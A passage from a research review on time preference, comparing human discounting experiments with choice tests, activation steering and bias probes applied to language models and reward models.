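None of these methods removes doubt about whether the later payment will arrive. A stranger's promise is less certain than cash in hand, and collecting the later payment may be a nuisance. Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to make payments on the two dates equally reliable. They sent every payment, including those due the same day, by personal cheque to the student's campus mailbox. Each student received at least $5 on both dates, so choosing only one date did not save a trip. Each also had a professor's business card with a number to call if a cheque did not arrive. In a follow-up survey, 97% said they trusted that they would be paid.

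These precautions may be why the students showed no present bias. If so, some of the apparent present bias in earlier experiments came from doubt that the later payments would arrive. Andreoni and Sprenger also raise the possibility that present bias should not appear at all in experiments with money, because people can spend the money whenever they like.

### Borrowing and saving outside the experiment

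People can spend money before or after they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% a year should accept any delayed payment that grows faster than 5%, even if they are very impatient, because they can borrow against it and spend the money today. Their choices would reflect the interest rate, not their impatience. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who spreads spending over a lifetime would spend only about a penny a day more after receiving $100. Even so, nearly 90% of the papers in their search treated the money as if people spent it on arrival.

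The evidence mostly contradicts the assumption that people spend each payment when it arrives. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and co-authors, participants could take a cheque immediately or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque then waited over two weeks to cash it. Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens followed 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974 and found that the return they demanded for waiting rose by 35 percentage points, but fell for households whose finances improved. People's underlying patience is unlikely to have changed so much in two years, and Krupka and Stephens attribute the rise to inflation and tighter finances. However, Andersen and co-authors found that their data fitted best if people did spend each payment when it arrived, although their estimate of utility curvature already assumed that people spend gambling winnings on arrival.

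### Larger sums and different wording

People discount larger sums less. *The Unified Tradeoff Model* (Scholten, Walters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $200 in a year, but who will typically prefer $2,000 in a year to $1,000 today. Curved utility predicts the opposite, because the benefit of the extra money should shrink as the sums grow. A single discount rate for a person is therefore an average over the sums the experimenter offered.

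The return people demand for waiting also depends on how the experimenter divides the delay. Daniel Read found that the total return people demanded over a period was about 40% higher when he split the period into shorter ones and asked about each. No discount function can produce that result, since the weights for the shorter periods should multiply to give the weight for the whole. Scholten and colleagues explain patterns like this partly by a "time bias", a fixed reaction to having to wait at all. It adds the same amount whether the wait is a week or a year, so dividing a year into four waits would add that amount four times.

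Small changes in wording can also shift the answers. According to Cohen and colleagues, people are more patient when the question gives a calendar date instead of a number of days, and when it explicitly mentions the zero payment, as in "$10 today and $0 next week". They demand more to delay a payment they expected now than they would give up to bring forward one they expected later. The order in which they think of reasons for and against waiting also affects their choices. An estimate from one wording may therefore not hold for another, and any attempt to adapt these methods to a reward model's scores will have the same problem.

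People treat delayed losses differently from delayed gains. Almost everyone says they would like to receive a fixed sum as soon as possible, but Scholten and colleagues report that people divide about equally between preferring to pay one sooner and preferring to pay it later. Labellers may therefore treat a response that prevents a later harm differently from one that brings a later benefit, and a discount rate for gains would not predict the difference.

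### Experiences instead of money

A discount function is supposed to apply to experiences, such as eating, resting or working, which are harder to move in time than money. Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to pick a snack to eat in a week's time, and 51% of the choices were unhealthy. When the week was up and they could choose again, 83% of the choices were unhealthy. In an experiment by Samuel McClure and co-authors, thirsty participants chose between a squirt of juice and a larger one five minutes later. About 40% took the earlier squirt if it was available immediately, but only about 20% did if both squirts were delayed by another 20 minutes. Saving or borrowing money could not explain reversals over such short periods.

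Effort tasks apply the same idea to work. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked participants to plan how much work to do in future weeks, then let some of them revise the plan once the work was due. They tended to postpone work. The estimated present bias was β = 0.90 for effort and 0.97 for money. At β = 0.90, people weigh work about 11% more heavily when they have to do it now than they did in advance. A student deciding whether to work through a lesson tonight is choosing about effort rather than money, so money experiments may understate how tempting a finished answer is.

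Experience-based methods also have weaknesses. A participant can rest after a hard session or skip a snack after eating one, which spreads the experience over other times. The experimenter still has to know how much worse the second hour of work is than the first. Choices also depend on what participants believe about the wait. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments, young children could have a lesser treat at once or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return, but nobody told them how long that would take. A child who gave up after a few minutes may have concluded that the wait would be long.

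### Estimates for people

The table converts several estimates into the present value of $100 due in a year.

| People and method | Estimate | $100 in a year is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending over the life cycle (Gourinchas and Parker) | 5% a year | $95 |
| Danish adults, joint estimation (Andersen and co-authors) | 10% a year | $91 |
| Danish adults, price list, value proportional to money (Harrison and co-authors) | 28% a year | $78 |
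| US students, convex time budgets (Andreoni and Sprenger) | 25–35% a year | $74–80 |
| Household savings and debt (Laibson and co-authors) | β = 0.50, δ = 0.96 a year | $48 |
| Adults in Kirby's control group, 27-item questionnaire | k = 0.013 a day | $17 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because the questionnaire's delays stop at about six months, and its sums are all below $100, where people discount most. Even so, the estimates vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from the methods. There is no single human rate to judge a reward model against. A fair comparison would need people and the model to face the same outcomes, delays and wording.

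Testing the labellers with a questionnaire would not show how they label, either. People's scores are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between sessions five weeks to a year apart in one study by Kirby. But Cohen and colleagues conclude that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the variation between people in real decisions that involve the future. A labeller's answers about money would probably be a poor guide to how they judge advice on studying or health.

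### Neglecting later outcomes without impatience

In all the methods above, experimenters tell people what they will get and when. In ordinary life, people often have to learn the consequences of an action from experience, and may learn the delayed ones badly. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) separated this problem from time preference by delaying the information about a reward but not the reward itself.

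Participants repeatedly chose between two options drawn from a set of six colours, or six patterns in a second study, each worth a different number of points. They saw the first part of an option's points immediately after choosing it and the second part only after their next choice. An option with a base value of 12 might show 8 points and then 4, or 4 and then 8, with a little random variation added to each part. Both parts counted equally towards earnings, and the experimenters paid everything at the end of the session, so even an extremely impatient person had no financial reason to favour the first part.

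Participants still gave the first part of an option more weight than the second, 2.4 times as much in the colour study and 1.4 times as much in the pattern study. The analysis covered 87 people in the first study and 90 in the second. Each person made 105 choices, and the analysis excluded the first 21. In the colour study, participants chose the better option 88% of the time when its larger part came first, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when its larger part came second. In the pattern study, the figures were 77% and 62%. The bias grew as the experiment went on.

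Participants seem unlikely to have shown the bias simply because they enjoyed seeing a high number sooner. Cotet and colleagues calculate that, in the colour study, they would have had to value seeing it a few seconds earlier at €1.09 or more over the session. Participants who ranked the patterns from memory afterwards also matched the order of the first parts better than that of the second, which suggests that they had mislearned the values. Eye-tracking offered little support for an explanation based on attention. People spent about 53% of their viewing time on the immediate number, and those who looked at it more did not reliably show a larger bias. The bias also did not depend on people making the choices themselves, since 57 people who first watched 63 of someone else's choices still gave the first part about 1.8 times as much weight as the second.

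Cotet and colleagues favour slower learning about delayed rewards as the main explanation. In their model, each new observation moves a person's estimate part of the way towards the observed value. In the colour study, the average step was 27% of the distance for immediate points and 14% for delayed ones. At these rates, someone starting from zero would learn 79% of a constant reward's value after five observations if it was immediate and 53% if it was delayed. The model is incomplete, because it implies that the gap should eventually close with practice, whereas the observed bias kept growing. A version with equal learning rates and equal weights also described about a third of participants best.

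A researcher who saw only the choices, and assumed that participants knew the true values, would infer a discount factor of about 0.41 per trial in the colour study and 0.72 in the pattern study. In both cases, participants would appear to discount the future without having any pure time preference. People with a stronger bias were somewhat more impatient in hypothetical choices between money today and money in a month, but only in one of the two studies where this was tested.

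Labellers could underweight later outcomes in the same way. In the previous section's scoring of the student's assignment, cutting the weight on the examination from 1 to 0.41 lowers the share of labellers who choose the lesson from about 88% to 28%, even though their patience stays the same. This example only shows how large the effect could be. The experiment involved points and delays of seconds, and most labellers judge a response without learning any of its consequences. The labeller closest to the experiment's participants is one who relies on experience, such as a teacher who sees at once that students like finished answers but discovers only gradually how they do in examinations.

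The result also complicates the case for hindsight feedback, because participants gave the delayed outcome too little weight even though they saw it one trial later, beside the option that had produced it. A judge who learns that a student got a good mark for an assignment, and months later that the student failed the examination, might likewise give the failure too little weight. Showing judges both results together could help, though Cotet and colleagues did not test that.

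## Choice tests on language models

Researchers have given language models many of the choices between sooner and later sums that economists give to people. On a common scale, the resulting present value of $100 due in a year ranges from about $5 to $63, and both figures come from the same model, Qwen3-8B, tested with two different methods. All of this evidence comes from policies rather than from reward models' scores.

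### The first estimates

Two early studies, Goli and Singh's *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) and Ross, Kim and Lo's *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that language models discount the future more heavily than people do. Goli and Singh, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimated a yearly discount rate δ for two groups of languages, where the yearly discount factor is 1/(1 + δ). In languages that let speakers describe the future in the present tense, the 95% confidence interval for δ was 1.715 to 1.948, so $100 in a year was worth $34 to $37 today. In languages that require a future tense, the interval was 1.948 to 2.210, or $31 to $34.

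These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. But the language comparison showed that the estimated discount rate depended on how the researcher asked the question, a problem that recurred in later studies.

### Money now or more money later

*Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a later sum of $500 to $30,000. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the answers to find the indifference point. They then fitted exponential and hyperbolic functions to the discount weights. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened.

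The researchers concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve does not establish that, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep enough to give the future little weight. The shape also does not show that a model has a single hyperbolic preference. Pretraining text comes from many writers, and the average of their preferences could look hyperbolic, as it did for the two groups of labellers earlier. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is.

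Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's 27-item questionnaire to four models. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day. Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all had a k of 0.0016, though their scores may match partly because 27 fixed items allow few distinct results. Kirby's human control group had a k of 0.013, so the models appeared to discount five to eight times less steeply. Telling the two Qwen models to answer as heroin users raised their k about 1.6-fold, not far from the doubling Kirby and colleagues found in people. Their k still stayed below 0.005.

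A second test on the Qwen models gave the opposite result. It kept each item's immediate sum and delay and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the answer flipped. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both above the human figure. These medians cover only the items where the answer flipped, which were 26 of 27 for Qwen3-4B and only 8 of 27 for Qwen3-8B. Language models were therefore several times more patient than people on the questionnaire, but may not be on other choices between the same kinds of sums.

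Written reasoning did not make the answers more sensible. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that cash in hand can meet immediate needs. In the role of a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, even though its reasoning at $925 still supported taking the $47. This mismatch is a fault, but the sharp switch alone is not, since any exact indifference point produces one. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, on the grounds that the delay might help with impulse control.

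*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested a wider group of models. It had them choose between a smaller sum today and a later sum of about $25, $55 or $85, and fitted a surface showing how the probability of waiting varied with the delay and the percentage premium. Anyone who discounts later gains should wait more often as the premium grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the surfaces did not show this pattern, even for several models that reason before they answer. Steering several of the models towards sadness did not reliably produce it either. A curve-fitting program would still return a value of k for such a model, but the value would not predict the model's choices.

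In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with an eight-row price list. The sums were tiny, with one row offering 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks. The models were to answer with only the number of the row where they would first switch to the later payment. The list could only measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so even a perfectly patient model would have scored 0.95.

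Mazyaki and colleagues mainly tested whether an instruction could change the models' answers. They told each model to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. The answers of DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which reason before answering, shifted by nearly the full 0.33 that the list allowed. None of the other ten models came close to that shift, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were scattered.

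GPT-4o's choices followed a smooth hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering*, but its answers to the price list were scattered. The stakes were $1,000 in *Utility Engineering* and 20 cents in the price list. *Utility Engineering* also asked for one choice at a time and averaged over both orders of the options, while the price list required GPT-4o to work through eight comparisons and report a single number. The scattered answers may therefore reflect trouble with the format more than any attitude to time.

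### Patience in a job search

A language agent usually makes a series of decisions, which a single choice between two sums does not capture. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a simulated job search to infer the patience of open models, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In each period, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer and can either accept it permanently or collect a benefit and wait for another. Accepting a wage w is worth w/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor per period.

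Suppose the benefit is $300 a week and every offer is either $900 or $1,000, with equal probability. A worker with an offer of $900 is indifferent between accepting and waiting one more week when

900/(1 − β) = 300 + β × 950/(1 − β),

which gives β ≈ 0.92. A worker who turns down $900 must therefore have a discount factor above 0.92. Cook and colleagues also included a chance that the whole process would end in any period, which lowers the value of waiting just as impatience does. With a 5% chance each week, turning down $900 would require β to be above 0.97.

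A consistent worker rejects every offer below the benefit and has one reservation wage, accepting everything above it and nothing below it. Cook and colleagues recovered discount factors from the models' decisions, but consistent preferences explained these decisions less well than they explained the same models' choices about how to divide money with another player. The inferred preferences were also more fragile. Part of the difficulty may be that a patient model accepts a poor offer because it can't calculate the value of waiting, and so appears impatient in the estimate. The opposite error is also possible. The reasoning of recent models showed some familiarity with the economics literature, so a model that recognises the job-search problem might recite the textbook solution.

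Cook and colleagues expected language models to be impatient because developers train them on the preferences of users, who tend to like direct answers based on limited information, without many follow-up questions. Such training should favour quick decisions. A reward model could plausibly make a policy hasty in this way, but haste in conversation is different from giving less weight to later outcomes. For example, an assistant that asks no questions might still recommend paying into a pension over spending the money on a holiday.

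### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take account of a deadline. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave a date by which the results would count, from one month to 50 years away. The researchers varied the size of the later sum, the scenario, the labels and the order of the options, which made 960 prompts per model.

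The informative deadlines were one, two and five years, because only the $20,000 arrives in time. Any coherent decision-maker would take it, however patient, so the test measures competence with deadlines more than discounting. Most models failed it. Qwen3-4B chose correctly only 24% of the time, and most open models of its size or smaller scored below 50%. Several leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored between 95% and 100%.

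Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without written reasoning, scored 50% because it almost always chose whichever option came first at these deadlines. At two years, it never chose the same option in both orders. Testing only one order would have produced a score near 100% or near 0%, depending on the order.

The Claude models chose the $20,000 almost every time for deadlines under ten years, then switched abruptly to the larger sum at ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as a simple cutoff rule rather than reasoning about which payment would arrive in time. The abrupt switch is weak evidence for this interpretation, because the later payment arrives at exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same switch. Better evidence comes from deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where both payments arrive in time but the smaller Claude models'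 answers began to depend on the order of the options.

The prompts without a deadline are a better test of time preference. Someone who discounts exponentially should wait for the $100,000 if their rate is below about 18% a year, and for the $500,000 if it is below about 40%. GPT-5.4 waited for the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for the larger sums every time. Claude Opus 4.7 also usually waited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose whichever option came second. It chose the later sum 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% when it came first, so its overall rate of 55% is very little evidence of how patient it is.

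### Where Qwen3-4B represents the preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the components that produce its choices. One method, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copies the internal activity of one component from one run into the other, and checks whether the choice changes. Another trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell short-term from long-term answers using the activity at a single layer. Four methods pointed to layers 17–35 of the model's 36 layers, and the three that did not rely on probes all singled out the attention component in layer 24. (Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text.)

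The model's internal activity represents deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. Attention turns this graded information into a preference for one of the two options at the point where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. This may help explain how a model can represent a deadline accurately and still choose badly. The model failed the deadline test even though the probe was 99.2% accurate at layer 26.

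The components at this location do not form a dedicated discounting module. When neither prompt had a deadline, patching had a strong effect mainly in the attention components of layers 21 and 22, which suggests that some of the other components process the text of the deadline rather than the model's default preference. Researchers could also use activity in layers 19–31 to predict with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, patching a single attention component restored at most about 30% of the original difference between the choices, compared with about 90% in the smallest models, so larger models seem to spread the computation across more components.

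The researchers also tried to change the preference by adding a vector to the model's activity as it generated text. They derived the vector from the difference between the model's activity on long-term and short-term answers. At layer 22, the strongest setting raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold, which would raise a 50% chance of the long-term answer to about 77%. The same vector shifted answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a crisis, towards long-term strategy or, with its sign reversed, towards immediate action. At a slightly higher strength, the text became incoherent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to the open questions, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ratings.

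### Steering advice about money

Mráz and Shenk (2026) used a similar technique on Qwen3-32B in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Shenk worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Mráz and Shenk derived the steering vector from pairs of answers to questions on topics such as project planning, where one answer had a 30-day horizon and the other a ten-year horizon. They tested the model with a prompt in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another sum later.

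The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the multiple at which the model was indifferent between the two sums. The geometric mean of these multiples was 2.67 without steering. At layer 40, strong steering towards the short term raised it to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times as large. At that delay, the indifference multiples for the two directions differed at least 56-fold.

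The unsteered average of 2.67 is close to what a hyperbolic discounter with k between 0.005 and 0.007 per day would produce on the same delays and sums. The model always chose the most probable next word in that test. When Mráz and Shenk sampled words with some randomness instead, the average rose to 3.22.

Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects, with no consistent direction, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The vector may not represent time preference alone, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day trips, moderate steering towards the long term helped the model satisfy more common-sense constraints, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering made it do worse. The study did not test whether a written instruction to think long term would have worked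 as well, although such an instruction was enough for two of the models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts the estimates to the present value of $100 due in a year.

| Model and method | Estimate | $100 in a year is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, choices in two groups of languages (Goli and Singh) | 172–221% a year | $31–37 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0016 a day | $63 |
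| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0025 a day | $52 |
| Qwen3-4B, varying the later sum (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | median k = 0.018 a day | $13 |
| Qwen3-8B, varying the later sum (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | median k = 0.057 a day | $5 |
| Qwen3-32B, advice to a user (Mráz and Shenk) | k ≈ 0.005–0.007 a day | $28–35 |

Some of the disagreement about whether models are more or less patient than people comes from which people they are compared with. Kirby's control group valued the $100 at about $17, while the studies of Danish adults gave $78 to $91. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire result of $52 is therefore patient compared with Kirby's control group but impatient compared with the Danish adults. Even the GPT models that Goli and Singh called impatient look more patient than Kirby's control group.

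The models also differ in age and size, but the results show no simple trend with either. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer versions of four model families on classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers, including the irrational answers that most people give. Claude 3 Opus matched people on four of six such questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, newer and larger models were more rational. A discounting task can involve both kinds of question, because a model has to calculate what an option is worth and decide how much the delay matters. A more capable model might therefore get better at the calculation while its preferences move closer to those of people.

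Reasoning before answering has no consistent effect either. In the tests by Mazyaki and colleagues, it helped two models follow instructions about time. It made Qwen3-4B refuse enormous returns, and it left several models in *Sparks of Rationality* without a sensible discount surface.

Option order matters especially because of how researchers estimate discounting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied risk instead of time, asking 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Each answer was a single token, such as "A" or "B", so the odds between the options depended only on the difference between two internal scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The models' rankings of the investments were mostly stable, but changing the order of the options, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the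 others, could change the size of that difference.

Such a change hardly matters when one option is strongly preferred. If the gap is 3 and a change of position reduces it by 0.5, the better option's share falls from 95% to 92%. If the gap is 0.2, the same change lowers the share from 55% to 43%, which reverses the majority choice. Discount estimates are sensitive to such changes because they depend on finding the indifference point, where the gap is zero. A model could have fairly stable preferences in easy cases and still produce very different values of k when the layout of the question changes.

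The studies also differ in whose money is at stake. In most, the model chooses for itself, although it has no use for $1,000, so its answer depends partly on the character it adopts. Mráz and Shenk asked for advice to a user, who may have debts, savings or doubts about the offer that the prompt does not mention. A model that recommends the immediate sum may then be acting cautiously on the user's behalf. The advice format is closer to the conversations on which developers train reward models, and a discount rate estimated from a model's answers about its own money may not apply to advice.

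### From a policy's choices to a reward model's scores

Even a stable estimate of a policy's discount rate would not give the discount rate of the reward model that helped train it. *Utility Engineering* warns against equating a reward model with a language model's own values. A policy's choices also reflect its pretraining text, any other training and the prompt.

The training objective from the first section shows what it would take to separate the reward model's contribution. If training reached the exact maximum of that objective, the reward model's preference for waiting would be

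r(later) − r(now) = penalty weight × (log-odds of "later" after training − log-odds before).

Suppose a model chose to wait 10% of the time before this training and 40% of the time afterwards. With a penalty weight of 0.2, this shift implies that the reward model scored waiting about 0.36 higher than taking the money immediately. The trained policy still takes the immediate sum 60% of the time, so a choice test would probably classify it as impatient, even though the reward model pushed it towards patience. Inferring the reward model's preference also requires knowing how the model chose before training, which a test of the finished model doesn't reveal.

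Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-4B with different post-training. With a two-year deadline, the original version chose the ten-year payment, which would arrive too late, 82% of the time, and its choices varied gradually with the deadline. The Instruct-2507 version chose it 50% of the time, and its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the options. Post-training can therefore greatly change how a model handles time. But the two versions differ in more than their preference training, so the comparison does not show what any reward model contributed.

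Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models answer preference questions more like people partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, the policy could be learning human attitudes to time from the reward model. Larger models may also have learned more from their pretraining text about how people answer such questions. Scoring the same sooner and later options with the reward model itself would help separate these explanations, although its scores may also reflect some attitudes from its own pretraining.

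## What probing of reward models has found

Researchers have probed reward models for many biases, including those based on race and gender, a preference for freedom over love, and a preference for long answers. A reward model outputs a score without an explanation, so researchers have to change the text and compare scores, or examine the network's internal activity. None of these studies was designed to measure discounting, but they suggest where a bias towards the present could come from and how easily a researcher could mistake something else for one.

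### Scoring every one-word answer

One way to probe a reward model is to pose a question that has a one-word answer and score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the model's vocabulary as the response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) for ten publicly available reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2. This exhaustive search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers.

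Two of the models came from the same developer, but one scored forms of "love" highest and the other forms of "freedom". Average scores ranged from about −30 in one model to 17 in another, so comparisons between models have to use each word's rank instead of its score.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models, and in five after a correction for how positive each word was. This would matter in a search for time preference, since a reward model could rank "now" above "eventually" just because "now" is a far more common word.

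### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model keeps the values of its base model, the language model it is built from. They studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked the answers using psychologists' word lists. The main lists covered "agency", the pursuit of individual goals (success, skills, capability), and "communion", or relationships with others (love, friends).

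For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would outrank one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

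In both model families, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words on average. The Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, and the Gemma-based ones had 5 and 0. The Llama-based models therefore lean toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

The reversal on negative questions is useful evidence that the scores reflect values. A model that values success should rank it low as an answer to "the worst thing ever", whereas a model that merely favours the word would rank it high for both the best thing and the worst. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not show this reversal. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based ones did on both questions.

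Christian and colleagues found the same agency and communion pattern in the base models' word probabilities, including those of versions with no training beyond pretraining. They also used the relationship between rewards and changes in log-odds from the end of the last section to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. For each word, this reward is proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under Llama to its probability under Gemma.

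Rare tokens distort this ratio. A token with a probability of 10^−6 in one model and 10^−12 in the other has a log ratio of about 14, even though both models would almost never produce it. Multiplying each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models corrects this. By this measure, "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

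These comparisons can't rule out differences in how developers trained the reward models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference labels, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. With about 77,000 labels, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 training steps, and then persisted. On another dataset, they varied the number of labels from 13,000 to 106,000. More labels reduced the gap, but about 100,000 were needed to mitigate it.

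Even that number was not always enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest dataset size. A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 labels. Their method, GRM, is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

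### How a reward model could inherit impatience

A preference for the present could pass from base model to reward model in the same way. Language models show time preferences in choice tests, and a reward model starts training with the base model's internal representations. Preference labels can correct an inherited time preference only if they contain evidence about it, and even a large dataset may contain little about delay.

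This is still a hypothesis. None of the word lists concerned time, and a reward model that inherits one value may not inherit another. The base model might also pass on patience. Comparing reward models trained on identical labels but built on different base models, as Christian and colleagues did, would show whether the choice of base model affects how scores respond to delay. It would miss a time preference that all the base models share, perhaps learned from similar pretraining text. Detecting that would require comparing the reward models' time preferences with those of the people who labelled the data.

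In 2023, Lambert and colleagues called for developers to check how the base model affects a reward model. Christian and colleagues have since done this for two broad sets of values, but nobody appears to have done it for time preference.

### Rewriting one feature of a response

Single words can't express much advice, so researchers study full responses by changing one feature and trying to keep the rest the same. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares two responses and proposes features that might explain why one scored higher. If it proposes the use of concrete examples, the method adds an example to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes one from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. The explanation passes only if both changes have the predicted effect.

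He and colleagues tested explanations of three reward models. The table shows the pass rates for explanations from an older method that uses a fixed list of features, from GPT-4o, and from the best explainer the team trained.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

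Even the best explainer's proposals failed more than half the time, either because the explanation was wrong or because the rewrite did not isolate the feature. A plausible explanation of why a response scored well is therefore weak evidence. If a reward model scored the finished assignment above the lesson, the cause might be the answer's confident tone rather than a preference for immediate help.

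Rewriting can also change more than the researcher intends. Moving a benefit from "tomorrow" to "in ten years" might make the advice less believable or the sentence less natural. He et al. mention a partial remedy from Reber et al., who change the feature in each response, change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both versions then contain any quirks that rewriting introduces, so the comparison cancels them out. It doesn't correct for the loss of believability, which comes from the delay itself.

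### Changing the prompt under the same response

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept the response fixed and changed one detail of the prompt. They took requests where race and gender should make no difference, such as one for cooking instructions, and wrote versions that mentioned a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored each response under both versions with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They analysed only responses that fit both versions without rewording.

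On average, the same response scored 0.243 higher under the white version of the prompt than under the black version, and 0.236 higher under the male version than under the female one. The white version received the higher score in 69% of comparisons, and the male version in 74%.

These averages are hard to interpret because scores under different prompts share no common scale. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt also does not affect the trained policy if the training algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, as the commonly used GRPO does.

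But a constant can't explain the whole result. Responses that the language model had written for the white version gained 0.331 from that version, while those written for the black version gained 0.153 from it. The difference of 0.178 shows that the reward model scored responses higher when they were tailored to the race in the prompt. The corresponding difference for gender was 0.291. Demir and colleagues also trained a small language model on these scores, and its answers came to depend more on race and gender.

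A test of discounting that put the delay in the prompt would have the same problem. Suppose a reward model gives the lesson 2.0 and the finished answer 1.5 when the student's exam is a week away, and 2.6 and 2.4 when it is a year away. The lesson's score rises, but only the change in its lead over the finished answer, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2, could be a sign of discounting.

### Length, tone and caution

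Length bias is an older, well-documented example of reward scores depending on a surface feature. Labellers may have good reason to choose longer answers, since these often contain more useful information, but a reward model can then learn to reward length itself. In an example from *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), a user asks whether AI developers should put transparency before profit. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model favoured a long, emphatic yes over a one-sentence answer that mentioned competing priorities, although the short answer was marked as better in the data.

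Reward models do not always score longer answers higher. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model built on Qwen3-32B gave its highest score for the capital of Italy to "Rome", above the longer and also correct "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". Length may raise scores more on open questions than on factual ones, where extra words add little.

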